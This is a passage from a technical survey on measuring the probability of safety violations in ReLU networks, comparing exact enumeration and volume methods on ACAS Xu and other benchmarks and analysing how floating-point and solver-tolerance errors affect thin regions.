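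In higher dimensions, one can estimate the volume by random sampling. Drawing points from a surrounding box does not work, because the polytope may fill almost none of it. Even a ball that touches every side of a 100-dimensional cube fills only about $2 \times 10^{-70}$ of the cube. Practical methods start from a shape of known volume, such as a small ball inside the polytope, and enlarge it in steps. At each step, a random walk inside the polytope estimates the ratio between successive volumes. Multiplying the starting volume by these ratios gives the total. *Efficient Random-Walk Methods for Approximating Polytope Volume* (Emiris and Fisikopoulos, 2013) reached dimensions of about one hundred. *A practical volume algorithm* lets the user set a target for the relative error but does not guarantee it, because the algorithm uses empirical tests to decide when the estimate has converged.

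### SpaceScanner: a guaranteed interval

For each set of path constraints, the procedure of Converse and colleagues produces a sound interval, meaning one that certainly contains the true probability. More computation can make the interval as narrow as the user wants.

A simple way to get such an interval for a polytope is to cover it with small boxes. The boxes that lie entirely inside give a lower bound, and adding those that cross the boundary gives an upper bound. With squares of side $\tfrac18$, 10 lie inside the trapezoid and 4 cross its boundary, so its area is between $\tfrac{10}{64}$ and $\tfrac{14}{64}$ (the true value is $\tfrac{12}{64}$). With squares half as wide, the bounds are $\tfrac{44}{256}$ and $\tfrac{52}{256}$, half as far apart. The method works for any distribution with independent inputs, because the probability of a box is then a product of one-dimensional probabilities.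 It takes much more computation in higher dimensions. In five dimensions, halving the gap between the bounds takes about 16 times as many boxes along the boundary.

The interval for the whole network also has to allow for paths that SpaceScanner has not explored. Every explored region has a violating part and a safe part, either of which may be empty. If $l$ denotes the lower bound on the probability of a part, the violation probability $p$ satisfies

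$$\sum_{\text{violating parts}} l \;\le\; p \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\text{safe parts}} l .$$

Suppose that an analysis of the small network has explored only the patterns 11 and 00, under a uniform distribution. The violating part found so far has area $\tfrac{3}{16}$, and the safe parts have areas $\tfrac{1}{16}$ and $\tfrac14$. Even if these areas are measured exactly, the violation rate could be anywhere from $\tfrac{3}{16}$ to $\tfrac{11}{16}$. Once all four patterns are known, exact measurements bring both bounds to $\tfrac{5}{16}$, and any remaining gap comes from measurement error alone. SpaceScanner therefore gives a guaranteed interval at every stage, and stopping early only makes the interval wider.

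### The fairness verifier: exact volumes, estimated weights

To compare how a network treats two groups, Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues have to measure the polytopes of accepted inputs and their pairwise intersections. They use a linear program to discard the empty intersections. They then need the probability of each remaining polytope under a distribution estimated from data.

Integrating the density directly was too slow in more than two dimensions, so the method divides the input space into an even grid and intersects each polytope with each grid cell. The program QHull computes the volume of each piece, which is then multiplied by the density at one point in the cell, and the results are added up. The volumes are exact apart from rounding, but the total is approximate because the density usually varies within a cell.

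For the small network, a coarse grid gives a violation probability that is 10% too low when the inputs have density $2x_1$ on the unit square. The exact probability is $\tfrac{25}{48}$, or about 0.521. The violating inputs all have $x_1 \ge \tfrac12$ and cover an area of $\tfrac{5}{16}$. A grid with two cells per side approximates the density there by its value at the cell centres, 1.5, so the estimate is $1.5 \times \tfrac{5}{16}$, or about 0.469. With four cells per side, the estimate is 0.516.

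Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues call the loss of precision small but give no figure for it, though they print their results to four decimal places, such as 0.1663 for one network trained on criminal risk scores. Their weighted measure is therefore an estimate, although the paper presents its method as a way to prove fairness. Using the smallest and largest density in each cell, instead of the density at one point, would give an interval guaranteed to contain the true value for the assumed distribution. In the example with four cells per side, this interval is wide, from 0.4375 to 0.594. They also define an unweighted measure, which is a plain volume and needs no grid, so it is exact up to rounding.

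The paper defines the weighted measure as the sum of two terms, one for each group. Each term should subtract the probability of the overlap under its own group's distribution, but the printed formula uses the other group's. This swaps the two overlap probabilities, so the sum is still correct even though the separate terms are wrong.

The grid also limits the number of inputs. With ten cells per axis, 11 continuous inputs need $10^{11}$ cells. The paper describes three datasets, including health records with 11 continuous inputs, but its fairness results cover only the other two, which have two and three. To compute volumes faster, Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues suggest Lawrence's formula, whose running time is proportional to the number of corners, but the instability that Büeler and colleagues found makes this risky. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues also suggest using a polynomial density, which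 is a better option because efficient methods exist for integrating polynomials over polytopes. The integral of the density $2x_1$ over a triangle is the triangle's area times the density at its centroid, so the example needs no grid.

### ProbStar: the Gaussian probability of a polytope

For a ProbStar whose Gaussian coefficients have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, Tran defines the probability as

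$$\Pr(C\alpha \le d), \qquad \alpha \sim \mathcal N(\mu, \Sigma),$$

where the rows of $C$ and $d$ are the inequalities of the predicate. For a box with independent coefficients, this is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, which software computes almost to machine precision. The input-set probability of 0.986574 that Tran and colleagues report for property 3 equals $0.9973^5$, the probability that five independent normal variables all stay within three standard deviations of their means.

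Other polytopes rarely have such a formula, though the trapezoid does. Give both coefficients mean 0 and standard deviation $\tfrac13$, so that the box again reaches three standard deviations in each direction. Write $\varphi$ for the standard normal density, $\Phi$ for its cumulative distribution function, and $t = 3\alpha_1$. For a given $t$, the other coefficient must lie between $-\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_1$, which has the probability $2\Phi(t) - 1$. The probability of the trapezoid is therefore

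$$\int_{1.5}^{3} \varphi(t)\,\bigl(2\Phi(t) - 1\bigr)\,dt = \Bigl[\Phi(t)^2 - \Phi(t)\Bigr]_{1.5}^{3} \approx 0.0610 .$$

The trapezoid fills 18.75% of the square but has only 6.1% of the probability, because most inputs fall near the centre. This probability has a closed-form formula only because the trapezoid's slanted sides pass through the mean. For the triangle with pattern 10, one slanted side misses the mean, so the integral, about 0.0077, has to be computed numerically.

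In two dimensions, a single numerical integral gives many correct digits. With five coefficients, the usual methods rely on sampling. Alan Genz's method uses the vector $C\alpha$, which is also Gaussian, with covariance $C\Sigma C^\top$. In the simplest case, this matrix is invertible and equals $LL^\top$ for a lower triangular matrix $L$. Then $C\alpha = C\mu + Lz$, where $z_1, z_2, \dots$ are independent standard normal variables. The first inequality limits $z_1$ alone, the second limits $z_2$ once $z_1$ is known, and so on. The method draws the variables in order within these limits, multiplies the one-dimensional probabilities of falling within them, and averages the product over many draws. Zdravko Botev's minimax tilting changes the distribution of the draws so that fewer are needed to estimate very small probabilities. Both methods return an estimate and an estimated error.

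The predicate of an ACAS Xu region complicates this, because it has more inequalities than coefficients. With 30 inequalities and five coefficients, $C\Sigma C^\top$ is a $30 \times 30$ matrix of rank 5, so the routine must be able to handle a singular matrix. Deleting redundant inequalities first makes the matrix smaller.

Tran describes the task as a "multivariate law under linear restrictions", the type of problem that minimax tilting addresses, but neither his slides nor the StarV paper names the integration routine. Tran and colleagues call the result of StarV's exact mode the precise violation probability and print it to six digits without reporting an integration error. The enumeration is exact, but the total is only as accurate as the numerical integrals being added.

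### How the errors add up

The error in the total depends on the type of error in each region. If the probability of each of $N$ regions is guaranteed to within $e$, the total is guaranteed to within $Ne$. If the errors are instead random and independent, with typical size $e$, they partly cancel and the total has a typical error of only $\sqrt N\, e$. Systematic errors do not cancel, and enumerating the regions more carefully does not reveal them.

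For property 2 and network 1.6, StarV's total is $9.07 \times 10^{-6}$, spread over 80,621 violating regions, so the average region has a probability of about $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. If the routine overestimated every region by $10^{-10}$, the total would be too high by about $8.1 \times 10^{-6}$, which is most of the reported value. Random errors of the same size would change the total by only about $3 \times 10^{-8}$.

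Tran and colleagues also estimated this probability by running the network on ten million random inputs. Four violated the property, giving an estimate of $4 \times 10^{-7}$. If StarV's total were right, one would expect about 91 violations, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would be less than $10^{-30}$. The faster mode, which drops improbable sets, gives a lower bound of $3.88 \times 10^{-6}$, so one would still expect at least about 39 violations. Either the integration routine greatly overestimates very small probabilities, or the two calculations used different input distributions or specifications, but the published figures don't show which.

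Network 1.7 passed the partition check, but this does not show that the probabilities computed for small regions are accurate. The network's 500 regions have an average probability of 0.002, about 18 million times the average for network 1.6, so the check would not reveal an error of $10^{-10}$ in each. To check the small regions, one could recompute a few hundred of their probabilities with a method that gives guaranteed bounds.

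## Network sizes reached and where the time goes

Computing the volume of one five-dimensional region is quick, but an ACAS Xu network can have more than a million regions in the input box of property 2. The table lists published runs of the exact methods. No run has a separate time for the volume step, so the last column shows what each total time covers.

| Method | Network and input box | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions | Violating regions | Cores | Total time | What the time covers |
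|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarV, 2025 | ACAS Xu 1.6, property 2 | 5 | 300 | 376,352 | 80,621 | 16 | 1,287 s | Enumeration and probabilities |
| StarV, 2025 | ACAS Xu 1.7, property 3 | 5 | 300 | 500 | 500 | 16 | 7.5 s | Enumeration and probabilities |
| StarV, 2025 | ACAS Xu 1.9, property 4 | 5 (one fixed) | 300 | 471 | 471 | 16 | 7.2 s | Enumeration and probabilities |
| Face lattices, 2020 | ACAS Xu 1.6, property 2 | 5 | 300 | 376,352 | Not given | 8 | 709 s | Enumeration and safety check |
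| Face lattices, 2020 | ACAS Xu 4.6, property 2 | 5 | 300 | 1,295,596 | Not given | 8 | 2,368 s | Enumeration and safety check |
| Face lattices, 2020 | Fitted function, 1 hidden layer | 2 | 1,000 | 192,709 | Not given | 8 | 803 s | Enumeration and safety check |
| Face lattices, 2020 | Unrolled controller, 9 layers | 3 | 1,427 | 25,312 | Not given | 8 | 449 s | Enumeration and safety check |
| Face lattices, 2020 | Unrolled controller, 14 layers | 3 | 2,292 | 25,312 | Not given | 8 | 837 s | Enumeration and safety check |
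| Face lattices, 2020 | Unrolled controller, 19 layers | 3 | 3,057 | 462,833 | Not given | 8 | 20,033 s | Enumeration and safety check |
| Face lattices, 2020 | Unrolled controller, 24 layers | 3 | 3,822 | 236,062 | Not given | 8 | 13,991 s | Enumeration and safety check |
| Exact preimages, run in 2023 | Vertical collision avoidance, average of 9 networks | 4 | 21 | Not given | 131 | Not given | 6,363 s | Preimage only |
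| Exact preimages, run in 2023 | Parking, average of 4 specifications | 2 | 20 | Not given | 13 | Not given | 3,175 s | Preimage only |
| Polyhedral marching, 2022 | Oscillator model | 2 | 40 | 248 | No specification | 6 | 2.45 s | Enumeration only |
| Polyhedral marching, 2022 | Pendulum model | 3 | 32 | 217 | No specification | 6 | 3 s | Enumeration only |
| Polyhedral marching, 2022 | Aircraft taxiing by camera | 2 | 1,100 | 244,920 | No specification | 6 | 3 hours | Enumeration only |
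| Fairness verifier, 2022 | Risk scores and incomes | 2 or 3 continuous | 24 or 32 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | – |

For the exact preimages, the "violating regions" are the polytopes that make up the preimage of one chosen output. Yang and colleagues took the unrolled controllers from an earlier benchmark. Each of these networks chains a controller and a model of the system it controls over several time steps, so it can have thousands of neurons but only three inputs.

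StarV and the face-lattice method produce the same number of regions in all three ACAS Xu cases that both sources list (376,352; 500; and 471). The two methods represent regions differently, so an error in either would probably have produced different counts. The agreement is therefore good evidence that both enumerations are complete.

The three StarV runs are part of a larger experiment in which Tran and colleagues ran 90 queries on ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2, 3 or 4. The queries took about 24 hours in total on 16 cores, and each took between 5 seconds and 2 hours. Yang and colleagues found 45 unsafe combinations of network and property, 39 of them for property 2, so the 90 queries are probably these 45 combinations, each run once exactly and once with StarV's filter for improbable sets. This is consistent with the total time, since exact runs for the 39 networks that fail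 property 2 would take about 15 hours at the speed StarV reached on network 1.6.

### How enumeration time grows

Each split turns one set into two, so an enumeration that ends with 376,352 regions has made 376,351 splits, not counting any that produced an empty copy. Most of the work is testing every neuron for every set, including the neurons that don't split it, so the time should be roughly proportional to the number of regions times the number of neurons.

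The timings of Yang and colleagues fit this well. On the property 2 box, their method found between 440 and 590 regions per second on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, although the number of regions ranged from 39,810 to 1,295,596. The running time per region per neuron was about 6 or 7 microseconds for these networks, and between 3 and 16 microseconds for their seven other networks, which have 500 to 3,822 neurons.

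In two of the unrolled controllers, neurons that never cause a split added running time but no regions. The 9-layer and 14-layer versions both have 25,312 regions, even though the longer one has 865 more neurons. The running time rose from 449 to 837 seconds because the method had to carry every set through the additional layers. By contrast, the 24-layer version has more neurons than the 19-layer version but only half as many regions, and it finished sooner.

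The number of regions is much harder to predict than the time per region. It depends partly on the size of the input box, since a smaller box leaves fewer neurons unstable. The property 3 box has about 1/8,000 the volume of the property 2 box, but the average number of regions across the 45 networks is only 57 times smaller, at 6,600 compared with 378,000. For network 1.1, the number is higher in the smaller box, at 70,631 compared with 39,810. The property 3 box covers aircraft at close range, where a small change in the encounter can change the best advisory, so the network probably has more boundaries there.

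Vincent and Schwager provide an unusually clean series for the growth with the number of neurons. They trained a network with two inputs and 40 hidden neurons to predict an oscillator's next state, then chained copies of it to predict several steps ahead. They used the chained network to find the states from which the oscillator settles down.

| Steps | Hidden neurons | Regions explored | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
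| 1 | 40 | 248 | 2.45 s |
| 5 | 200 | 7,362 | 98 s |
| 10 | 400 | 33,946 | 627 s |
| 15 | 600 | 85,217 | 2,280 s |

The number of neurons rises 15-fold over the table, and the number of regions rises 344-fold. For $n = 2$ inputs, the rule of thumb $N^n$ predicts that regions grow as the square of the number of neurons, which would be a 225-fold increase. The measured growth is close to this and far below the worst case, in which the number of regions doubles with every neuron. Between 5 and 15 steps, the number of neurons triples and the time grows 23-fold, nearly as fast as the cube of the number of neurons. The number of regions grows almost 12-fold, somewhat faster than the square, and the time per region doubles.

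The rule is better at describing how the number of regions grows than at predicting the number itself. For the single oscillator network, which has two inputs and 40 neurons, it gives $40^2 = 1{,}600$ regions, more than six times the true count. For the pendulum network, which has three inputs and 32 neurons, it gives 32,768, but the true count is 217. That is slightly fewer than the oscillator network has, so an additional input does not always increase the count.

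Polyhedral marching took about 44 milliseconds per region on the taxiing network, while the face-lattice method took about 2 milliseconds per region on ACAS Xu. The taxiing network has nearly four times as many neurons, and the methods were run on different computers, but much of the gap probably comes from the linear programs marching solves to find each region's facets.

### What the volume step adds

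Enumeration processes every region, but the volume step processes only those that violate the specification. The volume step's running time is the number of violating regions multiplied by the time per polytope, which depends on the number of facets and especially on the dimension. A network can therefore have a slow enumeration and a very fast volume step, and if it satisfies the specification, no volumes need to be computed.

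Yang and colleagues come closest to publishing separate times for the two steps, although they compute no volumes. Properties 1 and 2 share the same input box, so they enumerated the regions once for property 1 and reused them for property 2. On network 1.6, enumeration took 704 seconds and checking all the stored regions against property 2 took 5.8 seconds. Over all 45 networks, enumeration took 31,312 seconds and checking took 255. (Their summary lists only the 255 seconds for property 2, which makes the method look much faster than other verifiers that had to start from scratch.) Checking the regions against a specification thus adds less than 1% to the time, and anyone who keeps the regions can test a second specification on the same box in little extra time. A volume computation would still have to cut the violating regions and measure them.

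StarV computes the probability of each violating region, but we cannot tell from its total run times how long this takes. On network 1.7, all 500 regions are violating and the run took 15 milliseconds per region. On network 1.6, about one region in five is violating and the run took 3.4 milliseconds per region. If enumeration takes a fixed time per region and the probability calculation takes a fixed time per violating region, then 93% of the time on network 1.6 went into probabilities. But the run on network 1.7 lasted only about 7.5 seconds, and much of that may be start-up time. If StarV needs 5 seconds to start, the same calculation gives only 13%.

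NNV's running times do not show how much of StarV's time goes to enumeration either, although NNV also searches exhaustively, according to Tran and colleagues. On network 1.7, NNV took 0.94 seconds, an eighth of StarV's time, which suggests that StarV spends most of a small run on something other than enumeration. On network 1.6, however, NNV took 13,740 seconds, more than ten times as long as StarV's entire run.

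For plain volumes, we can make a rough estimate from the benchmark of volume algorithms that Enge repeated, but we first need a typical number of facets. When repeated splits produce 376,352 regions, the average region has gone through at least $\log_2 376{,}352$, or about 18.5, splits. Each split adds one inequality to the region's list, and the input box and the specification add 14 more, so the average region has at least 32. Some are redundant, so 20 facets is a reasonable guess.

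Enumeration probably takes most of the time with five inputs. For network 1.6, the face-lattice enumeration used about 1.6 hours of processor time. In Enge's benchmark, Lasserre's method took 0.14 seconds for an eight-dimensional polytope with 20 facets, and at that speed the network's 80,621 violating regions would take 3.1 hours on one core. The volume step should take far less than that because the regions have only five dimensions. A five-dimensional polytope with 20 facets has at most 272 corners, compared with 1,115 for the one in the benchmark, and Lasserre's method needs three fewer levels of recursion. With two or three inputs, enumeration should take an even larger share of the time, since polygons and small polyhedra are easier still to measure.

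By contrast, Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues identify the volume step as the bottleneck in their fairness verifier. They tested it on 64 trained networks, each with two or three continuous inputs and three or four hidden layers of eight neurons. Individual volumes are easy to compute, but the verifier needs many of them because it uses a grid to weight volumes by a probability density. If each axis has ten cells, one polytope can require up to 100 volume calculations with two inputs and 1,000 with three. The verifier also has to measure the overlaps between the accepted regions of two groups, which can greatly increase the number of polytopes.

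Their enumeration step also grows exponentially with the number of categorical features, because the verifier propagates every combination of categories separately. For example, 11 categorical features with ten options each would require $10^{11}$ enumerations. They list this as a limitation in addition to the grid, which limits how many continuous features the volume step can handle.

SpaceScanner has to measure more regions than a method that enumerates first, because it also uses the shares of the safe parts to determine when its list is complete. On network 1.6, this would mean measuring all 376,352 regions instead of 80,621. Bounding each region with small boxes also takes much longer than computing a plain volume, so the volume step is likely to take longer than finding the regions, even on ACAS Xu.

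Adding inputs slows exact volume computation much more than it slows enumeration. Testing a neuron on a star set means solving linear programs with one variable per input, and these remain fast with ten or twenty variables. In eight dimensions, at Enge's 0.14 seconds per polytope and with one region in five violating, the volume step would take about 30 milliseconds per enumerated region. The face-lattice enumeration of network 1.6 took about 15 milliseconds of processor time per region. This comparison is crude because the computers differ and face lattices also become slower in higher dimensions, but it suggests that the volume step starts to take longer than enumeration somewhere between five and ten inputs.

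Beyond that point, the total time may be impractical whichever step takes longer. Going from eight to ten inputs roughly doubles Lasserre's time for a polytope with 20 facets. If the number of regions followed the $N^n$ rule, the same two extra inputs would multiply that number by up to 90,000 for a network with 300 neurons. The pendulum network shows that the rule overestimates, but even a small fraction of that factor would increase the running time far more than the harder volume computations do, because both steps have to process the additional regions.

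### Exact and approximate preimages

Zhang and colleagues ran the exact preimage method of Matoba and Fleuret on nine networks for vertical collision avoidance, each with a single hidden layer of 21 neurons. The inputs are the relative altitude, the climb rates of the two aircraft and the time until they lose horizontal separation. The exact preimage had 131 polytopes on average and took 6,363 seconds. Zhang and colleagues' own method needed 12 polytopes and took 11.3 seconds, which is 564 times faster.

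These 12 polytopes lie entirely inside the exact preimage and cover about 91% of its volume, slightly more than the 90% stopping threshold that Zhang and colleagues set. So few polytopes are enough because each can span many linear regions. The method replaces the network with linear lower bounds on its outputs, and the inputs that satisfy the specification even under these bounds form one polytope. If the polytope is too small, the method splits the input box and tries again on each part. The coverage figure is an estimate because Zhang and colleagues estimated the exact preimage's volume by sampling.

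Most of the factor of 564 comes from the way the exact method searches rather than from exactness itself. With 21 neurons there are $2^{21}$, or 2,097,152, on/off combinations, so the average run took 3.03 milliseconds per combination. The parking network has 20 neurons and half as many combinations, and its average run of 3,175 seconds also comes to 3.03 milliseconds per combination. *PREMAP* gives separate times for four parking specifications whose preimages have between 7 and 20 polytopes, and all four took between 3,111 and 3,207 seconds. The running time therefore depends on the number of combinations and hardly at all on the number of polytopes, as one would expect from a program that tries every combination.

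As in the parking task, almost none of these combinations contain an input. In four dimensions, 21 hyperplanes create at most 7,547 pieces, which is 0.4% of the combinations. At the same speed per piece, an exact method that processed only these pieces would take 23 seconds, about twice as long as the approximation. Star sets and polyhedral marching both avoid the empty combinations, so either would have been a fairer comparison.

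The later version of the approximation in *PREMAP* also encloses the preimage from outside. On the same nine networks, the inner approximation took 10.8 seconds on average and covered 90.8% of the estimated volume with 15 polytopes. The outer approximation took 1.0 second and exceeded the estimated volume by 4.1% with a single polytope. Together they locate the volume within a fairly narrow range in 12 seconds, but for another advisory on one of the networks, the outer approximation alone needed 191 polytopes and 108 seconds.

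The approximation has a clearer advantage on larger networks. The exact method cannot handle even the smallest of the next controllers in *PREMAP*, which has two layers of 64 neurons. The approximation reached 75% coverage on a controller with two layers of 256 neurons in 590 seconds, using 677 polytopes. It also works on image classifiers, whose inputs have hundreds of dimensions. For a digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, Zhang and colleagues covered 75% of a small neighbourhood of one image with 247 polytopes in about two minutes. No exact algorithm could compute the volumes of such polytopes, so that coverage figure depends on sampling. Even for problems with few inputs, their method uses sampled volumes to choose where to split, because recomputing exact volumes at every step would take too long, and it calculates exact volumes only at the end.

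### Why one counterexample is so much cheaper

Tran and colleagues report that nnenum found a violation of property 2 on network 1.6 in 1.6 seconds, while Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, took 167 seconds. StarV took 1,287 seconds, about 800 times as long as nnenum, to visit all the regions and compute the violation probability.

Most of this difference comes from the number of violating regions. They make up 21% of all regions, so a tool that examined regions in random order would find a violating one after about five on average. To reach a region, it has to follow one set through all six layers, choosing a side at each of about 20 splits. It can ignore the sets on the other sides of those splits once it finds a violation, while an exact measurement has to process all of them, since each may contain more violating volume. Running the network once on the counterexample is enough to confirm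 the violation. On the two small queries, with 471 and 500 regions, nnenum still took 0.87 seconds, so roughly half of the 1.6 seconds may be start-up time.

A yes-or-no verifier can also skip safe parts of the input box. If an overestimate of the network's outputs on a large set contains no unsafe output, the verifier can discard the whole set without splitting it into linear regions. A method that measures violations could also discard such sets, since they add nothing to the violating volume. StarV's exact mode splits them anyway and reports all 376,352 output sets.

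Enumerating every region can be faster than searching for a single counterexample when violations are rare or absent. Yang and colleagues compared enumeration with several verifiers, including ReluVal, which computes bounds with interval arithmetic and repeatedly splits the input box. On network 4.6 and property 2, ReluVal found a counterexample in 0.04 seconds, while enumerating the 1,295,596 regions took 39 minutes. Network 3.3 satisfies property 2. ReluVal took 6,166 seconds to prove this, and Reluplex and Marabou both timed out after five hours, while enumerating and checking all 341,409 regions took 620 seconds on the same computer. Network 5.3 violates the property, but ReluVal took 13,524 seconds to find a counterexample, compared with 234 seconds for the full enumeration.

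## Numerical error in thin regions

Almost all of these programs use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits in double precision and about 7 in single precision. Every step from the network's weights to the total volume adds some error. This error is negligible for a region of ordinary shape, but if a region is so thin that its width in some direction is close to the solver's tolerance, the program can miss it or compute a volume many times too large.

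### From weights to inequalities

Within a region, each neuron's value is an affine function $z = w^\top x + t$, and a program computes $w$ and $t$ by multiplying weight matrices layer by layer. A sum of 50 products has a rounding error of up to about $50u$ times the sum of their absolute values, where $u$ is $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$ in double precision and $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in single precision. The next layer multiplies this error by its weights. If each of six layers enlarges the error tenfold, an error of $10^{-15}$ grows to $10^{-9}$.

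An error of $e$ in $z$ moves the facet $z = 0$ by $e / \|w\|$, so the facets of neurons that respond weakly to the input move furthest. If $\|w\| = 0.01$, an error of $10^{-9}$ moves the facet by $10^{-7}$.

Rounding causes much larger errors when large numbers cancel. Near $10^{17}$, double precision represents only every sixteenth integer. Take a network with one input between 0 and 1 whose first layer adds $10^{17}$ and whose second layer subtracts it, and let outputs of at least ¼ be unsafe. In exact arithmetic the output equals the input and the violation rate is ¾, but in double precision the output is always 0, so the violation rate is 0. A star set stores the inputs as $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. Adding $10^{17}$ changes only the centre, where the $\tfrac12$ is lost to rounding. The computed output is therefore $\tfrac12\alpha$, which is at least ¼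 on a quarter of the interval, so the computed violation rate is ¼.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues exploited rounding errors to attack a complete verifier, meaning one that always reaches the right verdict in exact arithmetic. They built networks whose true robustness was very different from what the verifier computed, and they hid a backdoor from the verifier in the same way. A very small perturbation of the weights defeats their attack, but they expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

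Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that ordinary trained networks are vulnerable too. They searched for inputs that a complete verifier had certified as robust even though a permitted change to the input altered the network's answer. Such failures occur where the network only just satisfies the specification. Missing one sliver of violating inputs there can make a yes-or-no verdict wrong, but it changes a computed volume only by the sliver's volume. The $10^{17}$ example shows that a volume can also be badly wrong, but only when weights or biases have very different sizes.

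In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity distinguish the network in exact arithmetic from the program that runs in practice, whose output depends on the precision and order of its operations. They built networks that detect the precision or order and change their behavior accordingly, and every verifier they tested failed on these networks. The exact network and its single-precision version also have slightly different violating sets, so the correct volume can depend on which one is meant.

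A second paper by Jia and Rinard, *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), avoids computing the geometry of regions. It adds a layer that rounds the inputs to a grid, then runs the network on every grid point. If the runs use the deployed program, floating-point error cannot make the verdict wrong. Adding the volumes of inputs that round to each violating grid point, then dividing by the total input volume, would also give the modified network's violation rate.

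### What a solver's tolerance permits

A linear-program solver accepts a point that slightly violates an inequality. Gurobi, one of the two solvers supported by Tran and colleagues' StarV, has a default feasibility tolerance of $10^{-6}$ according to its documentation, and users can lower it to $10^{-9}$. The default for HiGHS, an open-source solver, is $10^{-7}$. The tolerance applies to the inequality as written, so with Gurobi's default, an accepted point can lie $10^{-4}$ outside the boundary of a row $a^\top x \le b$ with $\|a\| = 0.01$. Scaling every row so that $\|a\| = 1$ before solving prevents this magnification. The tolerance is the largest violation a solver permits, and the actual violation is usually much smaller.

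The volume routine works from the inequalities themselves, not from the solver's optimal points. The tolerance therefore affects the volume only through three decisions that the solver makes earlier:

- **Is the set empty?** The solver may accept an empty set whose inequalities conflict by less than the tolerance. This does no harm if the volume routine then returns zero. Code that discards every set narrower than the tolerance does lose volume.
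- **Is the neuron stable?** If $z$ ranges from $-5 \times 10^{-7}$ to 3, the code may treat the neuron as on everywhere. No volume disappears, but the neuron's output is wrong by up to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ on a thin strip, which slightly moves the unsafe boundary there.
- **Is the inequality redundant?** The code may delete a row that cuts off only a sliver. The region then keeps a sliver that belongs to its neighbour.

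### A slab of width $10^{-7}$

Consider the region of the unit square where $x_1$ lies between ½ and $\tfrac12 + 10^{-7}$, which has area $10^{-7}$. Suppose its list of inequalities also contains a looser limit, $x_1 \le \tfrac12 + 1.1 \times 10^{-6}$, left over from an earlier split. To test whether the tighter limit is redundant, the program removes it and maximizes $x_1$. The maximum exceeds the tighter limit by $10^{-6}$, which is just within Gurobi's default tolerance, so the program may delete the tighter limit. That would move the facet outwards by $10^{-6}$ and make the region 11 times its true width. If the facet instead moved inwards by $10^{-6}$, the upper limit on $x_1$ would fall below the lower limit and the region would be empty.

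Even if both shifts are equally likely, the errors do not average out, because a width cannot be negative. The mean of the two computed widths, 0 and $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$, is $5.5 \times 10^{-7}$, more than five times the true width. Random errors in the facets therefore make thin regions appear too large on average.

The absolute error is only $10^{-6}$, but it matters if the slab is the whole violating set or if many similar slabs have errors of the same sign.

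### Why errors cancel between neighbours

Two neighbouring linear regions share a facet. Enumeration computes one row for this facet and uses it as $z \ge 0$ for one region and $z \le 0$ for the other. If rounding misplaces the facet, one region gains exactly the volume that the other loses, so the volumes of all linear regions still add up to the volume of the box, however badly the internal facets are placed.

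The specification also gives the violating part of the partition an outer boundary, between unsafe and safe inputs. Suppose a network outputs $x_1$ on the unit square, and outputs between $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12 + 10^{-7}$ are unsafe. The violating region is then a slab of width $10^{-7}$. If rounding moves the slab's upper limit outwards by $10^{-6}$, the safe region on the right shrinks by the same amount. The three areas still add up to 1, but the violation volume, which includes only the slab, comes out 11 times too large.

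Because a ReLU network is continuous, the output is the same on both sides of a facet between two linear regions. If the output is strictly inside the unsafe set there, the inputs on both sides are violating, and a shift of that facet cancels. Only the boundary set by the specification contributes a first-order error:

$$\text{error in the violation volume} \approx \delta \times \text{area of the specification boundary},$$

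where $\delta$ is the distance by which the boundary moves. In the earlier small network on the unit square, that boundary consists of three segments with a total length of about 1.21. Moving all of them outwards by $10^{-6}$ changes the violation volume from 0.3125 to about 0.3125012. A thick violating set is therefore safe from such errors, even if the enumeration cuts it into thousands of thin pieces.

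The cancellation requires both neighbours to use the same row. A redundancy test runs separately on each region, so it can delete a row on one side and keep the matching row on the other. The two regions then overlap, and the total exceeds the volume of the box.

### Corners and sums

When two facets are nearly parallel, a small shift in one of them moves their shared corner a long way. For example, in the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1, 10^{-5})$, moving the upper side up by $10^{-6}$ moves the left corner to $x_1 = -0.1$, which is 100,000 times as far. The area rises by only 21%, from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $6.05 \times 10^{-6}$, because the triangle is very narrow near that corner. In double precision the shift would be closer to $10^{-16}$, and the corner would move by about $10^{-11}$.

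Thin regions also cause a problem for the dual method of finding corners, which needs a point inside the polytope and divides each inequality by that point's distance from the facet. Inside the slab, the distance to at least one of the two long sides is at most $5 \times 10^{-8}$, so the method produces some dual points about 20 million units from the origin and others only about 2 units from it. If a linear program finds the starting point with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, the point may lie outside the slab, in which case the method fails.

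Adding many tiny volumes is much less of a problem. For $N$ positive terms, the relative rounding error of the sum is at most about $Nu$, where $u$ is the unit roundoff. For the 80,621 violating regions of network 1.6 and property 2, this bound is $9 \times 10^{-12}$ in double precision and 0.5% in single precision. Computing the violation probability by subtracting the safe probability from 1 is riskier. If the violation probability is $9 \times 10^{-6}$, getting its first two digits this way requires the safe probability to seven digits.

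### StarV's result for network 1.6

For property 2, StarV's exact violation probability is $9.07 \times 10^{-6}$, about 23 times the $4 \times 10^{-7}$ estimated from four violations in ten million samples. Sampling noise can't explain a gap this large, but a different input distribution, an error in the regions or an error in the integration could.

StarV cuts off the Gaussian at the edges of the input box, but this cannot account for the gap. The box contains 98.66% of the probability, so sampling only inside it would raise the expected number of hits by 1.4%. Sampling from the whole Gaussian would not lower that number either, because it would still include the violations inside the box and might add others outside. StarV computes bounds of $9.07 \times 10^{-6}$ and 0.0134 on the violation probability over the whole Gaussian.

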